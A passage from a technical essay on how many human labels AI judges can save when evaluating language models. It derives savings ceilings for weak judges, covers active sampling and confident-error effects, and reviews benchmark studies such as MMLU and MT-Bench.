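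*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) replaces the independent coin flips with a scheme that always selects the same number of items. For means, it reports no advantage over coin flips when the predictor is conditionally unbiased, as the recalibrated score is. Wu and colleagues also fix the number, by drawing items one at a time from those still unlabelled. They proved that when each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to the true size of its error, their method improves on coin flips to the extent that the errors have the same sign. The recalibrated score's errors cancel on average, so fixing the number of labels doesn't move the limit, although it can help when the predictor is biased.

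### The ceiling for a weak judge

From the proof of the two-fold bound, a weak judge has an average v of at least (1 − b)/2. To get from v to √v, note that v is at most 1/4 and √v therefore at most 1/2. Multiplying √v by itself gives v ≤ √v/2, or √v ≥ 2v. Hence

average of √v ≥ 2 × (average of v) ≥ 1 − b.

The variance under the best active sampling is thus at least (1 − b)²/n. Dividing b(1 − b)/n by this gives

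savings factor ≤ b/(1 − b).

This ceiling combines the variance formula of Zrnic and Candès with the condition of Dorner and colleagues, and it appears in neither paper. It applies to graded scores as well as 0/1 verdicts, because the condition on v requires only that soft accuracy be at most b.

| Model score b | Ceiling, uniform (2b) | Ceiling, active (b/(1 − b)) | Most labels saved, uniform | Most labels saved, active |
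|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 19 | 47% | 95% |

The near-limit judge reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling is exact. Its v is 0 on the outputs it accepts and 1/4 on those it rejects, so √v = 2v on every output. It rejects a share 2(1 − b) of the outputs, so active sampling multiplies its savings factor by 1/(2(1 − b)). At b = 0.9 it rejects 20% of the outputs and the multiplier is 5. At b = 0.6 it rejects 80%, and the multiplier is only 1.25 because active sampling can skip only the 20% it accepts.

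A more sophisticated estimator would not get past the ceiling. If the judge's report can take a limited number of values and the evaluator sets a quota of labels for each, then labels for outputs with the same report are independent 0/1 draws with the same probability f of being 1. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of f from m such draws has a variance below v/m, where v is the variance of one draw, and the plain average achieves this. To get past the ceiling, the evaluator must combine the report with information it doesn't contain, such as the subject of the question, to make a predictor that is no longer weak.

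For a judge that makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, the average of v is at least ε(1 − b)/2. The same steps give

savings factor ≤ b/(ε²(1 − b)).

Because ε is squared, a better judge raises this ceiling faster than it raises the ceiling for uniform sampling. If the judge makes half as many errors as a model with b = 0.9, the ceiling is 36, compared with 3.6 for uniform sampling. For a model with b = 0.6, saving half the labels is possible only if the judge makes at least 13% fewer errors than the model.

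When two models are evenly matched, b is about one half and the ceiling for a weak judge is 1, so the judge saves no labels. The judges in DSArena matched about 66% of human votes. At b = 0.5, that would give them an ε of 0.68, which is better than weak, and a ceiling of about 2.2. To reach that ceiling, a judge would have to pick the winner correctly every time in 32% of the contests, do no better than chance in the other 68%, and distinguish the two groups.

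### Nine hundred labels, five hundred, or one hundred

Suppose the company wants a standard error of 0.01 for a model with b = 0.9. This takes 900 human labels without a judge and 500 with the near-limit judge and uniform sampling, because the average of v is then 0.05 and 0.05/500 = 0.01².

Of those 500 labels, about 400 fall on outputs that the judge has accepted, and all 400 come back as correct. The other 100 fall on rejected outputs, where the label is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the company labels only rejected outputs, 100 labels are enough. It knows from the verdicts that the judge accepted 80% of the outputs, so its estimate is

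0.8 + 0.2 × (share of the 100 labelled outputs that are correct).

The share has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.01.

For this judge, the standard error is (1 − b)/√n at any b. With 100 labels, it is therefore about a tenth of the model's error rate, whether the model fails on 10% of outputs or 1%. Human labels alone become less efficient as failures become rarer, because most of them go to correct outputs.

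The 100-label design never labels accepted outputs, so its estimator is unbiased only if all of them are correct, and the labels cannot be used to check this. If the company draws half its labels uniformly to guard against this, it needs 167 labels, about 67 on accepted outputs and 100 on rejected ones. The savings factor then falls from 9 to 5.4.

### What the ceiling assumes

The first idealisation is that the evaluator knows v. If this were literally true, human labels would be unnecessary, because f is always at least one half for a weak judge's 0/1 verdicts, so v determines f, and the average of f is b. The formula describes an evaluator whose guess at v is good enough for choosing outputs, but who wants an estimate that remains unbiased if the guess is wrong. A real guess is less accurate than the formula assumes, so it saves fewer labels. The most harmful mistake is to underestimate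 v. Li and colleagues point out that the variance can "blow up" if an output is unlikely to be labelled and the judge's error on it is large.

Each output's chance of being labelled also cannot exceed 1. The company's 100 labels are spread over 4,000 rejected outputs, so each of those outputs has a 2.5% chance. With a pool of 500 outputs, the judge would reject only 100, and the company would have to label all of them. The standard error would still be 0.013, because the 500 outputs are only a sample of what the model can produce.

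This points to the remaining idealisation, that judged outputs are plentiful. The full variance under the best active sampling is

(average of √v)²/n + (variance of f)/M.

For the near-limit judge, the variance of f is 0.04. With 20,000 outputs the second term is tiny, and the company needs 102 labels instead of 100. With 1,000 outputs it needs 167. The size of the pool would matter much less if the company wanted only the model's score on those outputs, and not on the population they come from.

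An AI judge can supply plenty of verdicts only if they are cheap, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include the price of a verdict in their work on cost-optimal evaluation. Under their best rule, the chance of sending an output to the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a threshold. Every output above the threshold goes to the expensive rater. The rule also determines how many outputs to judge.

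Suppose a verdict costs a hundredth of a human label. For the near-limit judge, their formulas then give 2,400 verdicts and 120 human labels, which together cost as much as 144 labels. The cheapest plan with uniform sampling costs as much as 593. Paying for verdicts therefore reduces the advantage, but the company would still pay only a sixth of what 900 labels cost. The advantage would be smaller with an expensive judge, such as a model that reasons at length about each output.

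### Near-exponential savings from training a predictor

All these ceilings assume that the judge's information about each output is fixed. But human labels can train a new predictor of which outputs are correct. If that predictor becomes accurate quickly enough, the savings factor has no fixed limit.

In an extreme case, the 20,000 questions can be sorted by difficulty, and the model answers every question correctly up to some point and every question wrongly after it. The evaluator labels the middle question. If the model got it right, the boundary is in the harder half; otherwise it is in the easier half. Each label halves the remaining range, so 15 labels find the boundary and give the model's exact score on the 20,000 questions. Uniform sampling would need 900 labels for a standard error of one point at b = 0.9.

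*Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) turned this idea into a general method called PartiBandits. The method uses half of the labels to train a classifier by active learning, which picks the items whose labels best discriminate between the classifiers not yet ruled out. The trained classifier's predictions define the strata. The method then uses the other half of the labels to estimate the average within each stratum.

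This second stage starts by giving every stratum a minimum number of labels. It then repeatedly labels an item from the stratum where the estimated standard deviation, plus a margin for its uncertainty, is largest relative to the number of labels already taken. The margin keeps the method from undersampling a stratum because its first few labels happened to agree. As labels accumulate, the quotas move towards Neyman allocation.

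Morimoto and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the squared error of the estimate is of the order of

[ν + exp(−c × n/log n)]/n,

where c is a positive constant and ν is the error rate of the best classifier in the family from which the method chooses. If ν is zero, only the exponential term remains. Human labels alone have an error of b(1 − b)/n, so the savings factor then grows almost exponentially with n.

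The result assumes that active learning works so well that, with high probability, the trained classifier's error rate approaches ν near-exponentially as the number of labels grows. Morimoto and colleagues list several conditions under which known algorithms achieve this. These conditions limit the noise in the labels and the complexity of the family of classifiers, and c gets worse as the family becomes more complex.

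This doesn't contradict the ceiling for a weak judge, because a classifier that approaches zero error isn't weak. A weak predictor has an error rate of at least 1 − b, so the term ν/n is at least (1 − b)/n. This is more than the b(1 − b)/n for human labels alone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving.

If ν is above zero, the saving is again limited to a constant factor. Suppose the boundary lies at 90% of the questions, but a random 5% of the labels are the opposite of what difficulty predicts. The model score is then 0.86. Even for an evaluator who knows the boundary, v is 0.0475 on every question, so the savings factor is at most 0.12/0.0475, or about 2.5. Since v is the same everywhere, choosing questions by uncertainty adds nothing. Morimoto and colleagues proved that no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant for noisy thresholds of this kind.

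For language models, ν could be small only if some known feature of the outputs separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. That is hard to imagine when the label is a matter of taste, because two readers may disagree about the same output and no method can predict which of them will label it.

Morimoto and colleagues also tested PartiBandits on health records, with 500 random subsets of 10,000 patients each. They estimated the share of patients who were Black and had hypertension, using the probability that a patient was Black given their postcode. They kept only patients in the top and bottom 5% of that probability. Simple random sampling had smaller errors when there were few labels, but PartiBandits did better once the label budget was large enough.

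## What the judge's uncertainty must reveal

A weak judge reaches the ceiling of b/(1 − b) only if its confident verdicts are always right and the rest are no better than chance. Real judges also make mistakes when they are confident, and a few of these mistakes eliminate most of the saving.

### Errors among confident verdicts

Take a judge that confidently accepts 80% of the outputs and has no idea about the other 20%, half of which are correct. If the confident verdicts contain no errors, this is the near-limit judge, with a savings factor of 9 under the best active sampling. Now suppose that 2% of the confident verdicts are wrong. Of every 1,000 outputs, the judge accepts 800, and 16 of these are wrong. Another 100 are wrong among the 200 it can't decide, so the model score is 0.884. Human labels alone then have a variance of 0.884 × 0.116 = 0.1025, divided by n. The remaining variance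 v is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 on the accepted outputs and 0.25 on the others, so √v is 0.14 and 0.5. This gives

average of v = 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0657

average of √v = 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.212.

The uniform factor is 0.1025/0.0657 = 1.56, and the best active factor is 0.1025/0.212² = 2.28. The ceiling for a model with this score is 7.6.

| Confident verdicts that are wrong | Uniform factor | Best active factor | Share of labels on confident verdicts |
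|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 9 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.78 | 5.77 | 20% |
| 1% | 1.66 | 2.99 | 44% |
| 2% | 1.56 | 2.28 | 53% |
| 3% | 1.48 | 1.94 | 58% |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.60 | 64% |

The judge's accuracy equals the model score in every row, so the judge is always weak. As errors appear among the outputs it grades almost perfectly, the uniform factor falls slowly but the active factor falls sharply, because the best probability of labelling an output is proportional to √v, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number. These outputs take a fifth of the labels when the judge is wrong on one in a thousand of them, and more than half when it is wrong on 2%.

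The factor drops below 2 when about 2.8% of the confident verdicts are wrong. This threshold changes little with the size of the confident group. It is 2.3% if the judge is confident about 60% of the outputs and 2.1% if it is confident about 90%.

An error here means any difference from the human label, even if the human made a mistake or the question has no clear answer. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) cites a comparison that suggests how common such differences are. Two experts disagreed on 17 of 100 items. Two language models agreed on 86 of the same items, but on six of those, both experts had chosen a different label from the models. Those six are 7% of the labels the models agreed on, well above the limit in the table.

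In the paper's own study, four AI systems looked for a certain kind of threshold in the debt agreements described in companies' annual reports. Other language models then read a sample of the filings in full. Where all four systems had agreed that there was no threshold, these models found one in about 5% of filings under the researcher's definition, but in only about 1% under a narrower definition. In the table, these rates correspond to factors of 1.6 and 3, respectively. Whether the same verdicts are pure enough can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

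### Overconfident allocation

The best factors in the table assume that the evaluator knows how many confident verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 2% are wrong, but the evaluator believes there are almost none and spends only 5% of the labels on them. The variance times n is then

0.8² × 0.0196/0.05 + 0.2² × 0.25/0.95 = 0.251 + 0.011 = 0.261,

and the savings factor is 0.1025/0.261, or 0.39. The company would need two and a half times as many labels as it would without a judge.

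Nearly all of this variance comes from the accepted outputs. With 900 labels and a pool of 20,000 outputs, 45 labels represent 16,000 accepted outputs, so each stands for about 356. On average, the 45 include 0.9 errors. One more or one fewer error changes the estimated model score by 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the standard error of 1.1 points from human labels alone.

The reported precision can also be badly wrong. In 40% of repetitions, the 45 labels include no errors. The estimate is then 1.6 points too high on average, and because the accepted outputs seem to have no variance, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.7 points. That formula relies on large-sample theory, which is unreliable when the labels include only about one error on average. The estimator is still unbiased over many repetitions, but a company that runs it once has a 40% chance of getting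 a wrong answer that looks precise.

If the evaluator sets quotas by √v, a judge causes this only when it is so overconfident that it implies just one accepted output in 23,000 is wrong. If the evaluator sets them by the smaller of f and 1 − f, a confidence of 99.3% is enough when the true figure is 98%. With √v, moderate overconfidence is fairly harmless. A judge that implies an error rate of 0.5% instead of 2% still gives a factor of 2.03, but one that implies 0.1% gives 1.37, which is worse than uniform sampling with the same judge.

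The evaluator has more room for error in the other direction. The factor stays above 2 as long as about 35% to 70% of the labels go to the accepted outputs. Mixing the bad allocation half and half with uniform sampling would bring that share to 42% and the factor to 2.19.

Li and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose, using a survey taken after a US election. They trained a model to predict whether each respondent approved of a presidential candidate, but used so little data that its uncertainty estimates were poor. Over 500 trials, active sampling gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling with the same predictions, and its results varied much more from trial to trial. They traced this to a few extreme labelling probabilities. The intervals still kept their intended 90% coverage.

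An evaluator can find some confident errors without human labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "x > y" and "x < y", where exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate of such contradictions is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors, but the check misses every case in which the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no tighter lower limit is possible without labels, and that the corresponding upper limit is loose.

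The company therefore needs human labels on confident verdicts to set a useful upper limit. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2.8% are wrong, it would have to label about 106 of them and find no error. That is more than the 100 labels that could be enough for the whole estimate with the near-limit judge. To be equally sure that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, it would need about 3,000. These labels also count towards the estimate, but a company with a budget of 900 labels cannot confirm that its judge is good enough for a factor of 5.

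### Uncertainty about the output

The remaining variance concerns the human label of one particular output, but a judge's uncertainty may concern the question instead. Suppose the judge is uncertain whether A or B is the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model has answered D. The judge can still be certain that D is wrong, in which case a human label would add nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore define the input to their labelling rule as the prompt together with the response. In their experiments with graded scores on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that the judge gave to the model's answer, which also reflects uncertainty about that particular output.

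The distinction matters most when the model is right wherever the judge is. Consider yes/no questions, with a judge that answers 80% of them correctly and a model that also answers those correctly, plus half of the rest. The judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. Of every 1,000 outputs:

- 800 are correct and match the judge's correct answer, so the judge accepts them;
- 100 are correct but differ from the judge's wrong answer, so the judge rejects them;
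- 100 are wrong and match the judge's wrong answer, so the judge accepts them.

The judge rejects only correct outputs, so every error is among those it accepts. With uniform sampling, the savings factor is only 1.01. Dorner and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed 1.125 in such cases (Proposition 11), and it comes close to that limit only when the judge is right about half the time and the model about three quarters of the time.

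The best use of the verdict is to label only accepted outputs. They make up 90% of the pool and contain 800 correct outputs for every 100 wrong ones, so √v is 0.314, the average over the pool is 0.283, and the factor is 0.09/0.08 = 1.125. In general, the average of √v is √(a(1 − b)) and the best factor is

b(1 − b)/(a(1 − b)) = b/a.

Since a is at least one half and b is below 1, this is always less than 2. Allocating labels by verdict therefore cannot save more than half of them in this case, even though the general ceiling for a model with b = 0.9 is 9.

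The judge's confidence in its own answers could help if it showed which answers are guesses. Suppose the judge answers 600 of every 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on the other 400, getting 200 of them wrong, and its confidence perfectly separates the two groups. The model then makes no errors on the 600 and is right on three quarters of the 400. Sampling by the judge's confidence alone reduces the labels needed by a factor of 3, and combining it with the verdict raises the factor to 4.5. If the judge is instead as confident in its 200 wrong answers as in its right ones, the factor stays at 1.125.

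Both results depend on the model making more errors on the questions that are hard for the judge. If a model with b = 0.9 made errors equally often on the judge's easy and hard questions, the judge's uncertainty would be irrelevant. An evaluator who nevertheless put 80% of the labels on the hardest 40% of the questions would get a factor of 0.5.

### Shared errors

When a judge grades by comparing answers, its confident errors are mostly mistakes it shares with the model. With more than two options, wrong answers can differ, but they match more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU, whose questions have four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors,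 even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These figures can determine whether active sampling passes a factor of 2, even when the accuracy of the judge's own answers stays the same. Suppose a judge answers 85% of four-option questions correctly, the model answers 90% correctly, and both are wrong on 5%. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, 2.0% of the accepted outputs are wrong, and allocation by verdict can reach a factor of at most 2.1. At a match rate of 60%, 3.6% are wrong and the maximum factor is 1.6. At 87%, it is 1.3.

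Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge will therefore reject many correct outputs from a new model that is stronger than it is. A sampler that focuses on rejections will use much of its human labelling to confirm that the model was right.

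Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models as checkers of the same fixed claims. If two checkers accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

With rates of 10% and 5%, this is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the weaker checker shares all of the better checker's errors. In one of their tests, which used the models' internal activations instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, since much of it came from the first term.

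They also report that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure can't be applied to a good model's outputs, because pairing claims with their opposites makes half the set false, which gives the two models far more false claims to wrongly accept than they would get from a model that is right 90% of the time.

Asking the judge several times may not expose a shared error either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had models answer each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those were wrong. An evaluator who treated consistency as certainty would have skipped human labelling for all of those cases. However, GPQA is unusually hard, and consistency may be a better guide where models are usually right.

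### Two meanings of "no more accurate"

Every limit for a weak judge assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge reports its confidence, the model's score can be compared with either the accuracy of the judge's verdicts or its soft accuracy, which takes account of everything the judge reports. A judge can be weak by the first comparison and still be far better than the model at telling right from wrong.

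The extreme case is a judge that gives every output the verdict "correct". Its accuracy is b, so it is weak when measured by its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that averaging such verdicts gives every model a score of 1, whatever its true accuracy. The verdicts save no labels, but if the judge's confidence is 95% on every correct output and 60% on every wrong one, v is zero everywhere after recalibration. With plentiful judge scores, the savings factor then has no limit, even with uniform sampling. This doesn't contradict Theorem 10, because the soft accuracy is 1.

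A less extreme judge also labels every output "correct". For a model with b = 0.9, its confidence is 95% on 850 of every 1,000 outputs, all of them correct, and 60% on the other 150, of which 50 are correct. The uniform factor is 2.7 and the best active factor is 18, twice the ceiling for a weak judge. This judge looks weak only because its 0/1 verdicts use the wrong threshold. If the evaluator accepted only outputs with a confidence above 80%, the verdicts would be right 95% of the time.

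Actual judges lean in this direction. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", in which judges recognise most correct outputs but also accept many wrong ones, and finds that voting among several judges does not fix it. Accuracy figures can't show whether the judges' confidence separates the wrong outputs they accept from the correct ones, so this has to be tested empirically.

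Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement, the average of p and q, as a better summary of 0/1 verdicts. It is one half for a judge that always gives the same verdict. They prove that the squared correlation between verdict and label is at least 4b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)², so high balanced agreement guarantees some saving, while high plain accuracy does not. For a judge with graded scores, the evaluator should estimate soft accuracy from human labels before deciding which limit applies.

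### The test for beating a factor of 2

The best active factor is the uniform factor multiplied by 1 + c², where c is the coefficient of variation of √v. It exceeds 2 exactly when

c² > 2/(uniform factor) − 1.

| Judge | Uniform factor | c² | c² needed | Best active factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's judge (p = 0.9, q = 0.6) | 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 2% of confident verdicts wrong | 1.56 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
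| 3% of confident verdicts wrong | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.94 |
| Model right wherever the judge is | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 1.125 |

A judge can pass the test without being able to find the model's errors, if it can identify a large group of outputs that nobody needs to check. Suppose it identifies half of the outputs as certainly correct, and 80% of the other half are correct but the judge can't tell which. The uniform factor is 1.125, and most evaluators would dismiss the judge. But √v is 0 on the first half and 0.4 on the second, so c² is 1 and the best active factor is 2.25.

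0/1 labels limit how much v can vary. In simulations with such labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues observed that the errors of a more accurate judge vary less from output to output, so active sampling helps less. It also helps little when the judge is poor on every output.

The evaluator has to calculate c² from recalibrated scores. Before recalibration, the overconfident judge whose scores imply a 0.1% error rate when the true rate is 2% would pass easily, with a c² of 2.2 and a predicted factor of 5.8, but the actual factor is 1.37.

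When active sampling brings no gain, the result alone doesn't show why. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the public code of Zrnic and Candès on post-election survey data with different mixtures of active and uniform sampling. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture, and results were similar on three other datasets. The uncertainty estimates may have been poor, or the true v may have varied too little to matter. Sfyraki and Wang doubt that poor estimates are the whole explanation, but their theory covers only labelling probabilities that don't depend on the current item, so it doesn't show how much good item-by-item estimates would have helped.

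Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to measure the room for improvement by comparing their sampling rule with an oracle that used the judge's actual error on every item. The oracle did much better on several datasets, and they concluded that better uncertainty estimates would be valuable. But this comparison overstates the room for improvement, because the actual error reveals the human label, whereas even a perfectly calibrated judge provides only v. When an output is equally likely to receive either label, improving the judge's confidence estimates can't help the evaluator predict which one it will get.

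## Tests on benchmarks with answer keys

When a benchmark has an answer key, the key can replace human labels. Experimenters hide the key, reveal answers only for the outputs that a method selects, and compare the resulting estimate with the true score. Savings factors were below 2 in most of these tests. The exceptions involved judges that were better than the model they graded, and a few classifiers that almost never made mistakes.

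### Uniform sampling with the judges of 2024

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation between verdicts and labels for real pairs of judge and evaluated model, and calculated the largest factor by which any unbiased estimator could reduce the labels needed, even with unlimited verdicts. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards, but the two-fold bound depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it applies to any generation.

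On MMLU, the judge answered each question itself and accepted the model's answer if the two matched. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far worse than any of them. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, judged Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% correctly. For many pairs, the factor was well below 2.

MT-Bench consists of open-ended instructions, and each label records which of two models' responses the experts preferred. Dorner and colleagues took the experts' majority vote, dropped ties, and used GPT-4 to judge six models. Some factors came close to 2, but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the test, Palmyra X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B. According to Dorner and colleagues, the factors in earlier papers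 that combined PPI with language-model judges rarely exceeded 1.5 and never reached 2.

The factor rose slightly for every model when Llama 3.1 405B judged each MMLU answer with a probability instead of a 0/1 verdict. It was still below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly less accurate. It was just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

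### Subjects as strata

A judge that is weak on average can still be better than the model in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factors varied a lot between subjects, and most were higher than the factor for the whole test, but none exceeded 2. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects, and when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4, it did so in one. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, on which a good model makes perhaps a dozen mistakes, so a few of these seven cases could be due to chance.

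This is the closest their paper comes to testing non-uniform sampling, but it leaves most of the question unanswered. The strata were subjects, and a judge's confidence can vary from one history question to the next. Strata based on confidence would separate the questions where it is high from those where it is low.

The per-subject factors also exclude any gain from stratifying. The test covered each subject separately, so it never moved labels from easy subjects to hard ones.

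Because of these two omissions, a factor below 2 in every subject doesn't rule out a factor above 2 overall. Suppose a model scores 0.98 in half of the subjects and 0.78 in the other half, and the judge's factor is 1.5 in both halves. Compared with uniform labelling of the whole test, quotas proportional to size give a factor of 1.66. Neyman allocation, which puts about three quarters of the labels on the harder half, gives 2.06.

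### Active testing with a smaller model as guide

In active testing, one model's predictions determine which of another model's answers are labelled. The literature calls the first model a surrogate. We call it the guide because, in the methods below, it helps choose the items but doesn't contribute a score to the estimate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have the guide answer every question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all agree form a zero-entropy stratum. The rest form four equal strata according to how widely their answers are spread. For each stratum, p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Each stratum's quota is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75. The experimenters label a uniform sample within each stratum and weight the strata by size.

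They report how many labels this takes to match the mean squared error of uniform sampling:

| Benchmark | Guide | Graded model | Labels, uniform | Labels, guided | Saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% | 1.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% | 1.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% | 1.36 |
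| MMBench (images) | Qwen 3 VL 2B | Qwen 3 VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% | 1.18 |

The guide was the smaller or weaker model in every pair, which is the case the two-fold bound covers. The savings average 22.9%, a factor of about 1.3. The ceiling b/(1 − b) exceeds the largest factor in the table for any graded model that answers more than 58% of the questions correctly.

Better quotas would hardly have reduced the error further. With Qwen 3.5 2B guiding the 9B model on MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing budgets of 50 to 800 labels among the same five strata. On average, quotas proportional to stratum size reduced the squared error to 91.4% of that of uniform sampling (a factor of 1.09). Liu and colleagues' own quotas reduced it to 83.7% (1.19), and Neyman quotas calculated from the true standard deviations, which no evaluator would know, to 82.8% (1.21).

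The constant 0.75 limits how much labelling rates differ between strata. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, a question in the least certain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labelled as one in the most certain stratum. A constant of 0.5 did about equally well, and constants of 2 and 5 did worse.

The factor was limited because the strata carried little information about whether an answer was right. The guide is not given the graded model's answer, so its entropy reflects how hard the question is for the guide, which is only loosely related to whether the graded model answered it correctly. The method also discards the guide's own answers, which could have been compared with the graded model's to give a verdict on every question. The advantage of skipping this comparison is that the graded model has to answer only the selected questions.

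Liu and colleagues also tried an older estimator, which draws items one at a time and divides each result by the item's chance of selection. It did no better than uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, whether they measured the guide's uncertainty over tokens or over the meaning of whole answers. They attribute this to questions on which the guide was confident and the graded model was not. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so each one that was selected received a very large weight.

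### Larger gains, but often from a stronger guide

The same estimator did much better in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025). The guide reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32%, a factor of about 1.5. Reductions were typically 25% to 50%, and the largest was about 80%, a factor of 5.

These figures are hard to compare with the bound, partly because the study estimated log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A confident wrong answer adds far more to this loss than a hesitant one, so a small number of items can dominate the average, and finding them helps more than it would with 0/1 labels. Neither the two-fold bound nor b/(1 − b) applies to log loss.

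The other is that the guide was often the better model, even when it was ten times smaller. All the guides had labelled examples in their prompts, usually 50, while half of the graded models had none. On a set of financial news sentences, Llama 2 7B with examples was 91% accurate, and it guided the evaluation of models including Llama 2 70B without examples, which was 26% accurate.

The guide was weaker in every task when the graded model was Llama 2 70B with examples. Berrada and colleagues give the errors and accuracies from which the following factors can be calculated, for 200 labels:

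| Task | Accuracy of graded model | Accuracy of Llama 2 7B | Factor | Accuracy of Gemma 3 4B | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news sentiment | 94% | 91% | 1.81 | 91% | 1.90 |
| Film review sentiment | 94% | 92% | 1.20 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Subjective or objective | 96% | 90% | 0.83 | 94% | 1.13 |
| Hate speech | 90% | 89% | 0.85 | 89% | 1.08 |
| MMLU | 65% | 42% | 0.76 | 58% | 1.07 |

Except on the financial news, a weaker guide saved little, and Llama 2 7B made the estimate worse in three of the five tasks. When the roles were reversed and the 70B model guided the evaluation of the 7B model, the factors were 3.1, 1.3, 2.9, 1.6 and 2.2. Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern with uniform sampling, although they measured a different quantity and used a different method.

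One of the failures came from wrong labels in the benchmark rather than a weak guide. When Llama 2 70B guided its own evaluation on the film reviews, the factor was only 0.44 at 200 labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews with the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabelled. The guide classified these mislabelled reviews correctly and with high confidence, so they had a small chance of selection. When one was selected, it had both a huge loss and a large weight. The problem disappeared after they removed the reviews with high loss. An evaluator who relies on human labellers can't remove such reviews in advance, and would face the same problem whenever a labeller made a mistake on an easy item.

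### The graded model's own confidence

An evaluator can also use the graded model's own confidence instead of a second model. The "judge" then accepts every output, since each is the answer the model ranked highest, and the only information is the model's confidence in that answer.

Such a judge is nearly always weak in the sense the ceilings require. If at least half of the outputs are correct at every level of confidence, the recalibrated score f is never below one half, and the ceilings of 2b for uniform sampling and b/(1 − b) for active sampling apply. They can be exceeded only if, at some level of confidence, the answers are more likely wrong than right, as with the always-"correct" judge whose confidence separated right from wrong. A sensible classifier with two classes would switch to the other class for those answers.

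Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this kind of sampling on six classifiers. None is a language model, but the task is also to estimate from a few trusted labels how often a deployed model is wrong. They divide the items into strata by simple features, such as predicted class or image brightness, and give each stratum a share of the labels proportional to its size. Within a stratum, an item's chance of selection is proportional to a power of a score derived from the classifier's output, usually its uncertainty. The estimator weights each error by the inverse of the item's chance of selection.

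| Classifier's task | b | b/(1 − b) | Labels | Factor without strata | Factor with strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.990 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Undisclosed industrial task | 0.996 | 226 | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Pen-written digits | 0.962 | 25 | 40 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
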